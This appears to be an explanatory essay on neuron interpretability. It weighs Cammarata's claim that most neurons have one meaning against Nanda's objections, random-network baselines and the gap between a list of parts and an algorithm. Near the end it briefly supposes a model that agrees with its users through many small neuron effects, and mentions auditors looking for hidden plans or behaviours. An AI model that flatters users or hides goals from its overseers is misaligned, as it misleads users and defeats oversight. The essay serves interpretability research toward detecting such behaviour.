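Much of the argument concerns one neuron, 4e:55, in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, presented it as a clear example of a unit that mixes unrelated concepts, because it responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Years later, Cammarata opened the same grid of images and spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might all show. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says the V shape they shared was obvious almost at once.

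A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this V-shaped outline. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape.

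*Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to use. This became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He explains apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron begins with one trigger and adds related ones during training, like the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". In a network with little room, neurons respond to broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. With more room, that neuron divides into several for specific cars. The superposition hypothesis instead predicts that when a network is short of neurons, single neurons will start responding to unrelated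 things.

Theory partly supports both sides. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if each input contains only a few distinct concepts and activations cannot be negative, the statistically best code gives each neuron a single concept, but that with too few neurons the code becomes distributed, as superposition predicts. The dispute is therefore partly about whether real networks have enough neurons for the concepts they need. Cammarata's retrained image models stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes, which counts against a switch to distributed codes within that range. But a language model may need far more concepts than a model that classifies photographs.

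For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In small sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

He also warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single thing and on where the threshold for weak activations is set. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and it exceeds 5 on one token in 100,000. A threshold at half the maximum includes only those tokens. A threshold at the top 1% includes a thousand times as many, and the weaker activations it adds are likely to bring in more subjects. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives the lack of a stated threshold as one reason researchers gave up reading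 neurons directly. It proposes that they state the threshold and the set of test inputs in advance, so that others can repeat the reading on another model.

Cammarata adds that understanding a network is like solving a crossword, in that each explained neuron limits what the neurons around it can plausibly mean. If a neuron gets most of its input from neurons that detect ships and icebergs, "the Titanic" becomes a likelier description than "blockbuster films". But a wrong explanation of one neuron can also make wrong explanations of its neighbours look right. One could test whether neighbouring neurons help by giving an explainer descriptions of either connected or unrelated neurons and comparing how well it predicts held-out activations in each case.

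Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one dominant mode. This is firmer evidence because their method sorts a neuron's activations by the circuits involved and doesn't rely on someone finding a phrase that covers them. When more than one mode mattered, the number was still small. A neuron's important activations therefore serve a small set of functions, though not always just one, which is a more modest conclusion than the essay's title.

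### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

The essay gives some grounds for this. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that when a neuron responds to several different things, researchers should count it as a single unit whose meanings belong together, since the network evidently treats them as similar. Nanda could accept every observation about such a neuron and still call it polysemantic. So a higher share of neurons with "one main job" may partly reflect a more generous way of counting.

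*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%. This is presumably the source of the 2023 figure that Cammarata compares with his 90%. If so, the two figures use different standards, because the 2023 figure counts neurons whose explanations predicted their activations accurately, while the 90% counts neurons whose activations only seem, on inspection, to have a common subject.

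*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning. These are that the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists division into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron in Llama adds the name "John" in contexts about both the password cracker and the Gospel author, which looks like one causal role, but those inputs hardly form a coherent set.

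According to the paper, only two conditions define a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A V shape common to all the images is therefore not enough to show that neuron 4e:55 has a single meaning. If later layers used the neuron only to recognise cats and cars, "cat or car" would describe its role in the network better, even if many other V shapes also activated it.

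The modes that Tigges and colleagues measure come closer to this definition than a reader's impression does, but counting them still requires deciding how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes. If very small differences were enough, nearly every neuron would have several modes.

### Telling a real unity from an invented one

A phrase that someone finds after seeing the examples may fit them without describing what the neuron detects. "Things" covers cats and cars, and so does "objects with edges". To say what is wrong with such phrases, one has to consider the length of a description together with its accuracy:

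best score at length L = highest F1 that any description of at most L words reaches on new inputs

This score never falls as L grows. If a neuron has one meaning in a strong sense, the score is already high with a description of a few words. If a neuron has five unrelated triggers, the score rises in steps as the description gets long enough to name each of them.

Most tests don't limit the length of an explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature with five unrelated concepts can therefore score as well as a feature with one, as long as the explanation lists all five. Features that fire often benefit most, because the explainer gets more examples from which to identify each trigger. A high detection or simulation score does not, on its own, show how many meanings a unit has.

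One could try to settle the right length by adding the two costs together:

total cost = bits needed to state the description + bits needed to list its mistakes

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, specifying each word takes about 16 bits, and identifying one mistake among 100,000 test inputs takes about 17. Adding a word therefore lowers the total number of bits if it removes a single mistake, so on a large test set the description with the lowest total could be very long. This calculation is useful for choosing between descriptions, but it cannot show that the chosen one expresses a single meaning. Reporting the score at several description lengths is more informative.

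To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose neuron 4e:55 is on in 1,000 of 100,000 new images: 400 of cats, 400 of car fronts and 200 of other things.

| Description | Images it covers | Of these, neuron on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 500 | 400 | 0.53 |
| cats or fronts of cars | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |
| V-shaped outlines | 1,100 | 950 | 0.90 |
| objects with edges | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

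Here the V shape really does unify the nouns, because it is a shorter description than the list and predicts the neuron's firing better. If V-shaped outlines appeared in 10,000 of the images instead, the neuron would not fire on most of them. The F1 of the V-shape description would fall to 0.17, and "cats or fronts of cars" would be the better description.

The two descriptions disagree on V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and on cats and cars with rounded outlines, so these are the most useful test images. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should decide which images contain a V, since otherwise the definition of a V can shift to fit the results.

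The published examples are a partial test of this kind. The neuron fires for foxes, flames and bullet trains, which are neither cats nor cars, so these examples favour the V shape over the list. According to the Hindustan Times, it doesn't fire for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. The dobermann is a problem for the newspaper's version of the rule, "pointy objects", because many people would call its muzzle pointy. A rule about V-shaped outlines may fit better, depending on the angle of the photograph. The examples don't show how often the neuron fires on V shapes in general.

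Cammarata's stronger example is a neuron in a frontier language model. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses that contained strings in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words. The explanation that the neuron detects "pr" even in these forms predicts differences that a vague phrase could not. At the start of a string, Base64 encodes "pre" as "cHJl" and "bre" as "YnJl", so the neuron should fire on the first encoded string but not on the second.

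Recursive generalisation is less helpful for prediction. In hindsight, the links between the "do it yourself" neuron's triggers explain why they share a neuron, but from "diy" it could just as well have grown to cover hardware shops or handmade gifts. To predict the neuron's activations, one still has to list the triggers that actually developed, and each one lengthens the description.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty in terms of sets. If a concept is the set of inputs to which it applies, then the inputs that activate a neuron always form a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Whether a neuron is polysemantic then depends on the human vocabulary used to describe it. This favours Cammarata's view that polysemanticity is often a fact about the observer, but it also makes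 "every neuron has one concept" true by definition. The claim can be tested only if the concept must fit in a short description.

In their experiments on SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, plausible rules often failed that test. A language model produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that reached 75% balanced accuracy on held-out tokens. Testing on a held-out sample can also overstate how accurate a rule is. One feature covers most tokens that start with "b", but also "getBean" and "listBox". Its rule scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, because being too broad hardly lowered a rule's score on the sample.

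The researchers also had a language model judge whether the tokens that activate both features in a pair capture what the two have in common. The answer was yes for 38% of the pairs whose shared tokens had an accurate rule and 37% of the others, so its judgements did not indicate whether a rule would predict new cases. These were SAE features on a spelling task, and people examining neurons with better tools may judge more reliably, but the result is a good reason to test a unifying description before believing it.

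### Random networks and random directions

Even a description that passes such tests may describe something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and used them in the fuzzing test, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

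The random copies scored relatively low in the smaller models, but in the largest model their scores overlapped with those of the trained version. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect when there is nothing to explain.

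The random copies did well because a word still enters them as the same vector each time, and random layers preserve enough of this for an SAE to find features that respond to particular words. A description such as "the word *boat*" is then accurate, although the network has learned nothing about boats. A measure of how widely a feature's activation spreads across different tokens did separate the two kinds of model:

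entropy = −sum over tokens of p × log₂ p, where p is the token's share of the feature's total activation

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. It was generally lower in the random copies, whose features did not become more complex with depth.

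The descriptions are still accurate, since they predict the activations of the random features about as well as they should. But the result undermines the inference from "this unit has an accurate description" to "this unit is part of how the model reasons". It is uncertain how far this applies to neurons, because an SAE is trained to find sparse features, while the neurons of a random network are untrained. One test would be to have the agents that described Qwen's neurons describe those of a randomised copy. If they scored far lower on the copy, their 95% detection accuracy on Qwen would be much better evidence of learned computation.

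Some of the evidence for neurons could not have come from a random network. When Tigges and colleagues put simulated activations into the model, its predictions recovered, and a random network has no useful predictions to recover. Descriptions of abstract triggers, such as a feeling of vindication when a cheap purchase outperforms an expensive one, would also be hard to explain as responses to single words.

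Another check is to compare neurons with random directions, which are mixtures of neurons with random weights. If these mixtures had as few modes as single neurons, having few modes would be no reason to prefer neurons. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as baselines in their work on modes, and concluded that neurons are meaningful units of computation. The earlier comparisons with random mixtures favoured single neurons in AlexNet but not single entries in BERT's summary vector.

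Random directions are also a weak baseline for judging neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components were easier to interpret and gave a more complete account of the layer. So, at least in an early image network, neurons can be better than random mixtures without being the best units available.

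### From a list of parts to an algorithm

Suppose that every neuron had an accurate, tested description of when it fires. The strong feature hypothesis is the view that a full list of a network's meaningful units would amount to an understanding of the network. The main objection is that a list of parts is not an algorithm, which a network with two neurons is enough to show. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1:

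A = ReLU(x + y) and B = ReLU(x + y − 1)

A is active when at least one input is on, and B is active when both are.

| Inputs on | A | B | A − 2B | A − B | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns are the outputs of three networks that contain the same two neurons. The first network detects when exactly one input is on, the second when at least one is on, and the third when both are on. The neurons' firing rules are short, perfectly accurate and identical in all three networks. Only the weights on the neurons' outputs show which calculation a network performs.

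A catalogue of firing rules is therefore not enough to explain how a network reasons, but Cammarata proposes more than that. He wants to study circuits and the data that flow through them, and *Zoom In* already looked for algorithms in the connections between neurons. The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe also depend on these connections. Adding the connections to the catalogue would immediately distinguish the three small networks, but in a large model it would mean tracking a huge number of connections whose effects depend on the input.

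Neurons in combination can also have a meaning that none of them reveals alone. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of SAE features that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 of these pairs, a rule described the shared tokens well. In seven of the 37, a language model had found nothing in common between the two features. In one pair, one feature responds to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting, and together they pick out verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. Such combinations do occur, although Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks is far-fetched.

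A behaviour may not correspond to any single neuron. For example, a model might tend to agree with its users because thousands of neurons each make agreeable words slightly more likely. Each neuron's description could correctly identify that neuron's own subject without mentioning agreement. Someone could discover the tendency by adding up the neurons' effects or by watching what the model does, but not by searching the descriptions.

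Nanda also worries about completeness. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2% to 4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. If these were spread evenly, a circuit of 257 neurons like the one behind Llama's answer about Dallas would contain five to ten of them. They could be important, since Google DeepMind (2018) found, by deleting neurons from image networks, that the ones that were easy to interpret mattered no more than the confusing ones. The link that Tigges and colleagues found between importance and ease of description concerns strong and weak activations, so it doesn't show that the neurons nobody can explain are unimportant.

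How much unexplained neurons matter depends on what the explanations are for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team no longer aims for a complete understanding of models and instead tests its methods on specific safety-related tasks. A few thousand unexplained neurons are a serious gap for someone who wants to guarantee that a model has no hidden plan, but partial descriptions can be enough for an auditor trying to find a hidden behaviour, as Shone and Dunlap's work with fine-tuned models shows.

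One reply to the demand for a full algorithm is that neuroscientists often explain a system with a smaller model that predicts well. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe a nerve cell's electrical spikes with four variables. The FitzHugh–Nagumo equations use only two, and still reproduce the cell's threshold for firing and its repeated spikes under a steady current. They leave out most of what happens in the cell membrane, but researchers value them because the simpler system lets them see why the spikes occur. By this standard, an account of a language model doesn't need to include every neuron, and it can leave out most weak activations if its predictions stay accurate.

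The standard is reasonable but demanding, because a reduced model has to predict the behaviour of the whole system. Neuron descriptions have so far made predictions mainly for one neuron at a time. The circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement predict the model's behaviour on new sentences, but they still run on its real weights and activations. When Paulo and Belrose replaced the activations of a whole layer of units with ones predicted from descriptions, the result was no better than removing the layer's output.

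A reduced model also has to be small enough to understand. Describing each of the two poles of a million neurons in ten words would take 20 million words, the length of 200 long novels. Readers would need a shorter account of how the neurons work together, such as the grouped circuits that Arora and colleagues produce automatically. Grouping made the Dallas circuit much easier to read, but in the pills example two of the labels suggested the opposite of what their groups did.
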